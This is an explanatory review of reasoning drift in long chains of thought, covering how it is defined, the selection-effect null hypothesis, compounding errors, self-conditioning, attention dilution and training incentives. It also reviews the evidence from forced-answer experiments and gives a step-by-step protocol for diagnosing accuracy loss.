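# Mechanisms proposed for reasoning drift in long chains of thought

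## What goes wrong in long reasoning, and the explanations on offer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. These traces can be long. In *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay*, Lei, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave the small open model Qwen3-8B 60 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and its traces ran to about 16,700 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

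Longer reasoning generally lets a model solve harder problems. However, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), reports that several research groups have found that accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning trace, peaks and then falls. Reasoning drift is a loss of correctness or consistency within a trace as it grows longer. Researchers disagree about what causes drift and how much of the measured fall in accuracy is due to it.

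### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step, its input is the question followed by everything it has written so far (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*). The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the end of the input and repeats the process. It stops when it draws a special end token or exhausts its reasoning budget, the number of tokens it may generate.

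The model cannot erase what it has written, so a wrong line stays in the input for every token that follows, and the model can only write a correction further down. Because each token is drawn at random, the same model can get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next.

Attention is the part of the network through which the model draws on earlier tokens when it picks the next one. The model compares a list of numbers computed at the current position (the query) with a list computed at each earlier token (the key), and a closer match gives a higher score. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, then mixes in information from the earlier tokens in proportion to those weights. This happens in parallel units called heads and in successive layers. Because the weights add up to one, any weight on a useless line leaves less for the useful ones.

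Reasoning models owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning from checked answers. The model makes several attempts at a question whose answer the developers already know. A program checks each attempt, and the training algorithm then makes the tokens in better attempts more probable and those in worse attempts less probable. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, lists the checks used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek: matching the answer, running the code, and confirming that the output has the required format. DeepSeek gave that model no human-written reasoning to copy. Its traces were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began training its successor, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by first collecting thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning.

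Liu and colleagues point out that the reward usually depends only on the final answer. DeepSeek's algorithm gives every token in an attempt the same credit or blame, so if the attempt reaches the right answer, any muddled detour in it becomes more likely along with the rest.

### Three things that go by the name of drift

Here is an invented trace for the question "What is 47 + 38 + 26?"

1. 47 + 38 = 85.
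2. 85 + 26 = 111, so the total is 111.
3. Wait, did I carry correctly? Let me redo the first sum.
4. 7 + 8 = 15, write 5. 4 + 3 = 7. So 47 + 38 = 75.
5. 75 + 26 = 101.
6. Final answer: 101.

The right total is 111. The model reached it at step 2, wrote at step 3 that it might be wrong, and dropped the carry at step 4. The arithmetic in step 5 is correct, but it uses the wrong number from step 4.

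People who study drift may be asking about any of three things, most often lower accuracy in longer reasoning. This decline is an average over many traces, so no single trace can show it. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, added irrelevant mathematical statements to simple questions such as "you have an apple and an orange, how many fruits do you have?" Claude Opus 4 (a leading model at the time) was right nearly every time when it reasoned little, and 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its responses got longer, in a setup that sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length. Comparing responses to the same question keeps hard questions from being overrepresented among the long responses, but it doesn't establish that length caused the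 errors, since a response may run long because it has already gone wrong. The same researchers found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

A model can reach a correct answer and then abandon it within a single trace. To detect this, researchers cut the trace off at some point and ask the model to answer from the part before the cut. That part is called a prefix, and the result is a forced answer. In the example, a forced answer after step 2 would presumably be 111, while the trace ends on 101. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) calls this harmful overthinking. If the model had rechecked the sum, got 111 again and stopped, that would be verbose overthinking, which wastes tokens but does no other damage. In one of the paper's real cases, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared,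 then switched its answer to herring, even though herring increased in its own explanation.

*Know When to Stop* (2026) uses the term "answer drift" for a related failure. In two AIME problems it examines, the untreated model found the right solution, switched to other approaches (often more than once) and ran out of tokens without answering. Such cases are easy to find, but it is also easy to read too much into them. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) followed six models through their traces and found that later steps mostly leave accuracy unchanged, though harmful changes make up relatively more of the changes that do occur.

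A long chain of thought can also contradict itself. For example, step 4 gives 75 for a sum that step 1 put at 85, and no step mentions the conflict. *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of reasoning towards the best explanation, uses a grading model to go through each trace step by step and count unresolved contradictions separately from backtracks. An unresolved contradiction is a conflict that passes without comment. In a backtrack, the model explicitly recognises an error in its earlier text and changes direction. Long traces often reach the right answer this way, so counting both together as contradictions would penalise useful backtracking.

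*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) looks instead at whether the answer follows from the reasoning. Its categories include "contradictory reasoning", where parts of the trace support incompatible conclusions, and "reasoning reversal", where the answer differs from the trace's conclusion. It uses "reasoning abandonment" for answers that ignore considerations raised in the trace, not for cases where the model abandons a correct answer. Consistency is separate from correctness. For example, if the model had reached 101 at step 5 and then written 111 as its final answer, that would be a reversal even though the answer would be right.

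Other papers define drift differently. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) defines it as the expected change, from one step to the next, in the probability that a forced answer is correct, so positive drift is an improvement. *Characterizing and Mitigating Reasoning Drift in Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, applies the term to models that get locked into flawed patterns of reasoning. This is nearly the reverse of the example above, where the problem was that the model changed course.

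### Four explanations and a null hypothesis

Apparent drift in long reasoning may be only a selection effect, in which average accuracy falls because easy problems finish early and hard ones remain. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with four running traces, three of which hold correct answers. When two of the correct ones finish, accuracy among the traces still running drops from 75% to 50%, even though no answer has changed. The selection effect serves as the null hypothesis until evidence rules it out.

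Compounding errors is the simplest of the four explanations. If each step has some fixed chance of going wrong and the model never repairs a mistake, every added step lowers the chance that the whole chain is flawless, even though the model gets no worse as it goes along. On this account, the error at step 4 of the example happened by chance, and the needless recheck at step 3 was one more opportunity for error.

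Self-conditioning means that a model's error rate rises because its context contains its own earlier errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by planting mistakes in the record of a model's previous outputs. Later accuracy fell as the share of planted mistakes grew. The models in this test answered without reasoning first, and the paper reports that models that do reason first are largely unaffected.

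Self-conditioning is different from inheriting an error. Step 5 of the example inherits its error, since the addition is correct and the result is wrong only because it starts from 75. Under self-conditioning, the mistake at step 4 would make a new mistake at step 5 more likely. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) classed 89% of 484 errors by four open models as traps, in which an early deviation grows into a coherent but false line of reasoning. This is good evidence that early mistakes spread, but it does not show whether they make new ones more likely.

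The attention dilution explanation is that as the context grows, a fixed set of relevant tokens receives a shrinking share of attention, so a result from early in the trace has less influence when the model needs it. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) had models solve a problem after unrelated ones in the same context, and found that 10% to 16.5% of attention stayed on the earlier, irrelevant problems. Lei and colleagues measured the raw attention scores between the answer tokens and key earlier conclusions, before normalization into shares, and found that these also weaken with distance. Both studies measured attention, and linking their findings to wrong answers requires separate evidence.

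The fourth explanation is the training objective. Liu and colleagues show that GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero) penalises a long wrong response less per token than a short wrong one. This can make wrong responses longer without improving their reasoning.

The training objective is proposed to explain why traces are long, and compounding errors, self-conditioning and attention dilution to explain why length would hurt reasoning. Evidence for one kind of explanation is therefore not evidence against the other, and proving that a training loss rewards length does not show that length does harm.

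Several of these mechanisms can also operate together. Lei and colleagues start from an existing formula in which the chance of a correct answer is the product of the chances at each step, then multiply in a factor that shrinks as earlier conclusions get further away. In that model, attention dilution raises the error rate at each step, and the errors compound. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) likewise traces errors in long reasoning to the limited capacity of attention, and contrasts this with an earlier account in which the difficulty of the sub-tasks determines how fast errors accumulate. It is therefore often more useful to ask whether the error rate per step stays constant, and what changes it if not, than to ask whether compounding or attention is responsible.

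### The order of the checks

For someone with a failing model and limited time, the order matters, because the early checks can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Confirm that answers worsen. Follow the same traces over time and compare their forced answers at successive points. If the traces still running keep their answers, the falling average is a selection effect.
2. Compute what constant error rates predict. Measure the error rate per step on short chains and extrapolate. If the real decline is no steeper, compounding is enough to account for it.
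3. Vary the mistakes in the context while holding its length fixed. A change in later accuracy then points to self-conditioning.
4. Vary the length while keeping the content correct, for instance by inserting neutral filler between an early result and the place where the model needs it.
5. Inspect the training loss, to see whether it treats long and short responses differently. This requires the training code, or at least an honest description of it.
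6. Compare repeated samples of the same question. Wrong answers that scatter suggest random slips, and wrong answers that agree suggest a systematic fault.

Checks 3 and 4 have to be separate experiments. Mistakes accumulate as an ordinary trace gets longer, so an investigator who sees accuracy fall can't tell whether the mistakes or the length caused it.

Most of the controlled evidence comes from small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Zhou and colleagues worked with models of up to 8 billion parameters on consumer graphics cards, and Lei and colleagues tested their method on models of up to about 35 billion. These models are practical to study because measuring attention inside a model requires access to its parameters, and following hundreds of traces through repeated cuts takes a lot of computation. Gema and colleagues did test leading commercial models, but those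 were the leading models of mid-2025.

The strongest models of late 2026 sustain far longer work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a November update from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to the update, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures measure human working time, not how many tokens a model can write in one trace before it drifts. Still, they make it risky to assume that an error rate measured on a model of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters applies to the strongest models.

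## Checking that answers really get worse with length

Plots of accuracy against reasoning length often slope down at the longest lengths. The model may be losing correct answers as it reasons further, or the slope may only reflect which traces remain at those lengths. Both produce the same curve, so it is worth finding out which is happening before looking for a mechanism. In a careful study of small models, Zhou and colleagues found that the slope came from this selection effect.

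### Commitment and verdict

At any point in a trace, the commitment is the probability that the model's answer would be correct if it had to answer immediately. The verdict is the probability that its final answer will be correct if it continues until it finishes or runs out of budget. Stopping at that point improves accuracy exactly when the commitment is higher than the verdict.

Forcing the model to answer estimates the commitment. To estimate the verdict, a researcher restarts the model several times from the same prefix, lets each run finish, and counts how many reach the correct answer. Many tools estimate only the verdict. For example, process reward models, which score partial solutions, often learn from this count.

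The chance that a trace will end correct is not enough to decide whether to stop it early. In Zhou and colleagues' example, two traces each have a 50% chance of ending correct, but the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in one and a 25% chance in the other. Stopping now would raise expected accuracy by 25 percentage points in the first trace and lower it by 25 in the second.

Watching the verdict over time doesn't help either. Suppose a trace has a commitment of 90% and a verdict of 60%, because the model tends to switch from the right answer to a wrong one on this kind of problem. If the forecaster is perfect, the 60% already allows for that tendency. As the trace continues, the verdict will rise on some runs and fall on others, but the average of the possible next verdicts is still 60%. If that average were 55%, the current verdict should be 55% too. Probability theorists call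 such a quantity a martingale. The average verdict can therefore stay steady while the model abandons correct answers.

The commitment has no such constraint, and its expected change at each step is what Zhou and colleagues call drift. When the trace ends, the current answer is the final answer, so the two probabilities coincide. Adding all the expected changes still to come to the present commitment therefore gives the verdict:

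verdict = commitment + expected total of the remaining drift

In the example, the remaining drift is −30 points, so stopping now would gain 30 points. Whether stopping helps depends only on the total drift over the remaining steps, so a harmful step is no reason to stop if later steps will probably repair the harm.

### Splitting a falling curve in two

Accuracy curves usually average over the traces still running at each length. Take a length T and a later length T′. The "early group" is every trace still running at T, and the "survivors" are those still running at T′. All the survivors were in the early group. The change in the curve is the survivors' accuracy at T′ minus the early group's accuracy at T. Subtracting and adding the survivors' accuracy at T splits this into two parts:

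change in the curve = (survivors at T′ − survivors at T) + (survivors at T − early group at T)

The first bracket is the within-group change. It compares the same traces at different times, so it measures the effect of further reasoning on their answers. The second bracket, the composition change, compares two groups of traces at the same time and can be large even if the model never changes an answer.

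In the four-trace example from the previous section, accuracy fell from 75% to 50% when two correct traces finished. The two remaining traces, one correct and one wrong, had 50% accuracy at both lengths, so the within-group change was zero. The composition change was 50 − 75 = −25 points, which is the entire fall. If the two finished traces had stayed in the count, accuracy would have been 75% throughout.

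The within-group change subtracts the traces that went from correct to wrong from those that went from wrong to correct. It can therefore be positive even if some traces went from correct to wrong, and finding those traces takes a separate experiment.

### What the small models did

Zhou and colleagues mainly tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It attempted 367 problems from the harder levels of MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. A 7-billion-parameter version attempted 262 of the hardest. Each model wrote one trace of up to 4,096 tokens per problem. Every 512 tokens, the researchers copied the trace, closed the copy's reasoning section and asked for an answer, while the original continued unchanged.

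Accuracy among the smaller model's traces still running rose from 30.0% at 512 tokens to 56.7% at 2,048, then fell to 48.3% at 4,096, when 151 traces were left. The table splits the change between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens into its two parts, for this model and others.

| Model and setting | Change in the curve (points) | Within-group | Composition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
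| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning 3.8B | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B on OlympiadBench, a harder test | −4.4 | +7.3 | −11.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

Wherever the curve falls, the changing composition of the traces accounts for more than the entire drop. The last row is the least certain, because its within-group figure has a 95% confidence interval from −4.4 to +21.8. The row gives no evidence that reasoning past 4,096 tokens hurts accuracy, but it doesn't establish that such reasoning helps. The within-group figures are sums over short intervals, each with a different set of surviving traces. The 151 traces that ran to the full length lost 0.7 points in their final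 interval, which is well within the noise.

In the same data, a plot of final accuracy against trace length is misleading. Accuracy fell by about 9 points per 512 tokens in both main models. Sorting the problems by difficulty, the obvious correction, removed only about 8% of the slope in the smaller model and 3% in the larger. Most of the slope came from truncation, because about four in ten traces had hit the token limit and these filled the longest bins. Among traces that ended on their own, the slope shrank to 2.4 points per 512 tokens in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger.

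To look for hidden losses, the researchers took every trace from the 1.5B model that gave a correct forced answer by 2,048 tokens, and ran four fresh continuations from the first checkpoint where it did so. Since the forced answer was correct at all 379 of these checkpoints, any continuation that ended with a wrong answer was a loss.

The average loss was 3.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.2 to 5.2. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the correct answer. At 13 points at least two lost it, including three where all four did. The losses also clustered by problem. In a separate run with eight traces for each of the 367 problems, 3.4% of traces had a correct answer early but ended with a wrong one, and the ten worst problems accounted for 40% of those cases.

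The researchers chose the 379 points without looking at how the original traces ended. Twelve of those traces had ended with a wrong answer, and continuations from those twelve points kept the right answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% from the other points. This mattered because a study that started from known failures would have put the loss at about 52 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues estimated how much perfect stopping could improve accuracy by replaying an oracle, a hypothetical rule that uses the correct answer to stop each trace at the first checkpoint where the model has reached it. On held-out traces, the oracle raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the 1.5B model (from 77.3% to 79.1%) and by 2.5 points for the 7B model (from 77.5% to 80.0%). Each gain comes from only two traces, out of 110 and 80 respectively, that reached the right answer but ended on a wrong one.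 The confidence intervals run from zero to 4.5 points for the smaller model and from zero to 6.2 for the larger. The oracle also used 39% fewer tokens, so early stopping may still be worthwhile for that reduction. Of the 44 practical stopping rules they could replay on the smaller model, none improved accuracy while using fewer tokens.

These results cover only small models and mathematics. Zhou and colleagues ran the 1.5B model four times on each of the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and found no trace that lost a correct answer. But only 12 of the 120 traces had a correct answer by 2,048 tokens, and zero losses out of 12 is compatible with a true loss rate as high as 25%.

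### Why another study finds far larger losses

Caldarella and colleagues also force answers from partial traces, and their results look much worse. They split each trace at its line breaks into pieces they call utterances, then force an answer from the empty trace and after each utterance. Their oracle stops at the first prefix that gives a correct answer. The table gives the oracle's accuracy for two language models on AIME 2025 and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

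| Model and test | No reasoning | Full trace | Stopped at first correct prefix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

The gap between the last two columns is the harmful overthinking rate, because the oracle differs from the full trace only on questions where the model had a correct answer and lost it. The rate here is 20% to 33%, compared with 1.9% to 3.8% in Zhou and colleagues' models.

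Part of the difference probably comes from how often each team looked. The first-correct-prefix method gives credit for a correct answer at any point, however briefly the model held it. If a model is floundering and its forced answers are guesses, one of them may happen to be right, and the method will record a solved problem that the model went on to spoil. With a chance q of a lucky hit at each look, and m independent looks, the chance of at least one hit is

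1 − (1 − q)^m

Suppose each check of a partial trace has an independent 1% chance of finding the correct answer by luck. A 4,096-token trace checked every 512 tokens gets 8 checks, so the chance of at least one lucky hit is about 8%. Qwen3's AIME traces averaged 372 utterances, and checking after each one would raise that chance to about 98%.

Real looks are far from independent, since neighbouring prefixes share nearly all their text. GPQA questions have four options, so a few dozen independent guesses would almost certainly include the right one. Yet Qwen3 wrote about 125 utterances per question and still never gave the right answer on 22.1% of them. So the formula exaggerates the size of the effect, but the direction is certain because adding looks can only add correct answers to the record.

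In 240 of their own traces, Zhou and colleagues counted 5 harmful cases with checkpoints every 1,024 tokens, 5 with checkpoints every 512, and 7 with checkpoints every 256. The two extra cases were brief correct answers that fell between the wider-spaced checkpoints. Requiring the same correct answer at two checkpoints in a row cut the 7B model's harmful cases from nine to three, so most of its apparent losses depended on a correct answer at a single checkpoint. Forced answers can also be poor predictors of a trace's final answer. When the researchers inserted a false correction, most forced answers went wrong at once, but nearly all the continuations recovered.

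Caldarella and colleagues argue that the early correct answers are not just lucky guesses. If they were, harmful overthinking should be most common on multiple-choice questions, where a guess is more likely to be right. Instead, they found it in 24% of free-form questions and 11% of multiple-choice ones. The argument is reasonable, but the two formats contain different questions, and a format that draws longer traces also gives more chances to find a correct answer along the way. Qwen3's score of 25.0% on AIME with no reasoning is better evidence for their view. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would almost never succeed. Some of the early correct answers must reflect something the model knew, even if it had only seen the problem in training.

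They also repeated the analysis on one image-reasoning model with different random seeds, a reworded prompt and a second program for extracting answers. The order in which problems first became solvable barely changed. This is good evidence that the measurement is repeatable, but weaker evidence against luck, because a problem whose answer is easy to reach by chance would become solvable early every time.

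The models and token budgets also differ. Zhou and colleagues' main runs used small models on problems they mostly solved, while Qwen3 and InternS1 faced harder tests and wrote much longer traces. However, the harmful rate varied little with difficulty or length in Zhou and colleagues' data. The 1.5B model's rate was 3.8% on OlympiadBench, where it solved fewer than half the problems, and 3.3% on MATH-500 with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Checking after every line would probably raise these rates, but they would have to rise about tenfold to match the AIME result. A clean test would apply both spacings to the same long traces from a larger model, but neither team did this.

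The AIME figures may also come from very few attempts. The 2025 competition had 30 problems, and Caldarella and colleagues' appendix does not give the number they used. Qwen3's percentages correspond to 3, 7 and 11 out of 12, and InternS1's to 2, 7 and 13 out of 18. A single pass over all 30 problems cannot produce these percentages, but a subset of the problems could, as could two passes for Qwen3 and three for InternS1. If Qwen3 made only 12 attempts, the rise from 58.3% to 91.7% is a difference of four traces, and the 95% interval for its harmful rate runs from about 14% to 61%. GPQA is the better guide because it is a larger test.

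The two teams disagree over how many answers models lose, and neither found a practical way to recover them. Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping the reasoning once the forced answer had stayed the same for several utterances. Waiting for five matching answers cut the average trace from 17.2 utterances to 8.9, and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. Waiting for two cut the average to 5.1 utterances, and accuracy fell to 63.2%.

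I would treat the first-correct-prefix gap as an upper limit on harmful overthinking.

### Varying the budget on the same questions

Another way to rule out selection is to keep the questions fixed and change how long the model reasons. Gema and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine models: three Claude models from Anthropic, three o-series models from OpenAI, and three open-weight models.

In their controlled set-up, the researchers gave the model a token budget and instructed it to use all of it, with prompt keywords ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink". For the o-series models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings. Models did not follow the budgets exactly, but they wrote more when asked for more. In the natural set-up, which produced the DeepSeek-R1 result in the previous section, the researchers did not specify a length and ranked each model's responses to each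 question.

They built most of their tasks to bring out a decline. The two counting tasks surround trivial questions, like the earlier one about fruit, with irrelevant mathematics or Python code. In the grades task, the model predicts a student's grade from details such as study hours, sleep and stress. The zebra puzzles, which come from an existing benchmark, are logic grids in which each clue rules out some arrangements.

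| Task | Larger requested budget | Longer natural response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting, irrelevant mathematics | Worse in all three Claude models; flat, better or noisy in the rest | Worse in seven of nine models; o3-mini and o3 hold steady |
| Counting, irrelevant code | Worse in all three Claude models; better in the o-series; no clear trend in the open-weight models | Worse in Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; flat or noisy in the rest |
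| Grades, no examples given | Worse in Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1; better in Qwen3-32B; noisy in the rest | Worse in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini; flat or noisy in the rest |
| Zebra puzzles | Better in the Claude models and o3-mini; noisy in the rest | Worse in all nine models |

Selection cannot explain these declines. Every question appears at every requested budget, so the set of questions stays the same and the composition term is zero. The natural set-up also holds the questions fixed, by ranking responses within each question.

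The decline might have other causes, since a larger requested budget also changes the prompt, and an instruction to use every token might itself hurt performance. Gema and colleagues tested this with a prompt saying the model need not use its whole budget. The Claude models still got worse on the counting task with irrelevant mathematics. With irrelevant code, Claude Opus 4's drop was smaller than before, so the instruction may have caused part of the original drop.

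The zebra puzzles are harder to interpret because the two set-ups give opposite results. Many of the long natural responses may have run long because the model had already made a mistake. Truncation could also contribute, since a response that hits the limit would be among the longest and count as wrong. The researchers estimate that even the largest grid needs only about 6,400 tokens, well under the 16,000 allowed for reasoning, but this assumes that the model never backtracks.

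In the grades task, study hours predict the real grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. When the prompt included example students with their grades, the models had something to check their theories against, and longer reasoning no longer made predictions worse in any model except o3-mini.

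The standard arithmetic benchmarks that showed no decline were MultiArith, ASDiv, GSM8K and GSM-IC. The GSM-IC result is surprising because that benchmark also adds irrelevant sentences to its problems. Distraction alone is evidently not enough to make answers worse as reasoning gets longer.

These results conflict less with Zhou and colleagues' than they first appear to, because the net effect of further reasoning depends on how many answers are already right. Suppose that with more reasoning a model corrects 10% of its wrong answers and loses 4% of its correct ones. Starting from 50% accuracy, it gains 5 points and loses 2, a net improvement of 3. Starting from 98%, it gains 0.2 points and loses 3.9. The same two rates therefore make accuracy rise on hard problems and fall on trivial ones. Claude Opus 4 began the counting tasks near 100%, so it had almost nothing to gain from reasoning.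 This can't fully explain its decline, because strong models also start high on simple arithmetic and do not decline there. The constructed tasks must also increase the rate at which models lose correct answers.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication. It took 11 existing datasets and added irrelevant documents, unrelated chat histories or misleading text written to resemble the question. With these distractions in the prompt, accuracy declined as the models' reasoning grew longer. This fits Gema and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning does the most harm when the prompt contains distractions.

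The models in that study, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b, date from 2025. No one appears to have published a repeat on the leading models of 2026, so applying the result to them would be risky. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) compared eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters. They sorted the reasoning models into short-horizon and long-horizon types because the models differed so much in how quality varied with trace length and difficulty. An investigator therefore has to run the check on the model that is failing.

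### How to run the check

1. **Fix the questions and write down the protocol.** Use the same questions at every length. Record the token limit, the sampling settings, the spacing of the forced answers and the exact words that force them. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns that accuracy figures are hard to compare across studies without the inference protocol, and the tenfold gap between the two harmful overthinking rates is a good example.

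2. **Separate the truncated traces.** Plot accuracy against length with and without the traces that hit the limit. If the slope nearly vanishes without them, try a larger limit before anything else.

3. **Force answers at a fixed spacing.** Every 512 tokens is a workable start. Use a copy of the trace, so that the original continues unaffected. Then repeat on a subset with closer spacing, and count separately any correct answer that appears at only one checkpoint.

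4. **Follow fixed groups.** For each pair of lengths, compute the within-group and composition changes. If the within-group change is flat or positive, the falling curve is a selection effect and needs no further mechanism. Individual traces may still be losing correct answers.

5. **Continue from the same prefix.** Take every trace at its first correct checkpoint, whatever happened to it afterwards. Run at least four fresh continuations from each, with the same settings and the remaining budget. The share that end wrong is the loss from continuing. Plan for a large sample: Zhou and colleagues wanted at least 30 harmful cases from their first 367 traces and got 10. At their overall rate of 3.4%, 30 cases would take about 900 traces.

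6. **Vary the requested budget.** Run the same questions at several budgets, once with an instruction to use all the tokens and once without. A decline that appears only with the instruction may come from the prompt.

If steps 5 and 6 show real losses, the next step is to sort them by problem. When a few problems produce most of the losses, as in Zhou and colleagues' data, later experiments should focus on those problems, because an average over the whole set will barely show the effect.

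## Working out how much damage compounding errors would do

If a model does lose correct answers as it reasons, the next step is to work out how much of that loss a constant error rate would produce by itself.

### The baseline

Suppose each step is correct with probability p, the steps succeed or fail independently, and any error ruins the result. Two steps then succeed with probability p × p, and n steps with probability

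p^n

To find the longest chain that the model completes with probability s, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. That gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha and colleagues call this number the horizon length.

| Step accuracy p | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 90% probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 |
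| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten lets a model complete a chain about ten times longer with the same chance of success. Sinha and colleagues optimistically conclude that raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, which looks negligible on a test of short questions, greatly increases the length of the tasks a model can finish. But a user who needs 90% success instead of 50% can rely on the same model for less than a sixth as many steps.

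The estimate also depends on what counts as a step. Qwen3-8B's traces on AIME problems ran to about 16,700 tokens. If an error at any token could ruin the answer, half of such traces would avoid a fatal error only if the model made one about once in 24,000 tokens. Either the model is that reliable, or most of its errors aren't fatal.

### From exposure bias to "doomed"

Researchers worried about accumulating errors before reasoning models existed. Developers first train a language model to predict each token of existing text from the real tokens before it, but when the model generates text, it has to continue from its own tokens. This mismatch is called exposure bias. By the mid-2010s, many researchers believed that it made errors compound, because an odd token puts the model in a context unlike its training data, where another odd token becomes more likely. This is a stronger claim than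 the baseline, which assumes a constant error rate.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested whether errors compound in a model trained on Wikipedia text. They gave the model either genuine passages or passages it had written itself, and scored the next 20 tokens it produced. If errors compounded, the gap between the two scores should have widened with longer passages. The gap was around 1% or less and did not widen as the passages grew from 20 to 60 tokens. Shuffling the words of a genuine passage did more damage, but the text improved again as the model kept writing, an effect He and colleagues call self-recovery. Human raters gave continuations of 60-token genuine passages 3.61 out of 5 for quality, and continuations of the model's own passages 3.59.

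These scores measure how good the new text looks, and a model can return to fluent English without recovering a lost fact or correcting a wrong subtotal. He et al. point out that a model that ignored its context would pass their test.

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) reached the opposite conclusion using mathematics from imitation learning, the study of systems that learn by copying an expert. If the model's average error per step is ε on the expert's text, its total error over T steps of its own text lies between Tε and T²ε. The total is Tε if errors never cause further errors, and can reach T²ε if one error can spoil every later step.

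When a small version of GPT-2 continued Wikipedia passages up to 512 tokens, total error grew faster than length but stayed close to the lower limit. When the model always picked the most probable token, its error was 61% above the level with no snowballing, whereas the upper limit would allow hundreds of times that level. With more random sampling (a temperature of 1.2), the excess was only 25%. The "expert" was another copy of GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, and its judgements of garbled text may also be unreliable.

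Arora and colleagues reasonably object that the earlier study relied on an informal definition of exposure bias. Still, the two studies' results are not so far apart, since both allow for some accumulation of errors and neither shows a runaway process. Neither team measured whether the model's reasoning was correct.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, claimed that models which write one token after another diverge exponentially from the correct answer and that the current architecture allows no fix, according to *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023). A slide by LeCun (2024) gives the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as P(correct) = (1 − e)^n, where e is the probability that any token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. LeCun wrote in a Twitter thread, reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, that training can make e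 smaller but can't eliminate the problem. He still called such models "doomed" at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The exponential error-compounding argument has proved a poor forecast. A model that can complete a week of expert work must either have a very small error rate e or be able to repair its errors. But the formula is sound, as Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. Researchers need to test whether errors are independent and whether the model can recover from them.

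The formula also assumes a strict definition of error. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, state the formula for a task with exactly one correct response, where any other token is a mistake. That definition suits copying out a long number, but a mathematics problem usually allows many correct traces, and a model can depart from one and still follow another. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* similarly objected that text can be unlike the training data and still be coherent and true.

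### If only some tokens carry the risk

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that a single error rate per token averages over two very different kinds of token. Most tokens follow from grammar or from what the text has already established. A minority, which they put at 5% to 10%, depend on distant context or settle something important, such as a factual claim or a logical connective. With k of these key tokens among n, their formula is

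P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key and e_non are the error rates of key and other tokens. Take 1,000 tokens. If each has a 1% chance of a fatal error, the answer survives 0.004% of the time. If only 90 tokens carry that risk and the rest carry none, it survives about 40% of the time.

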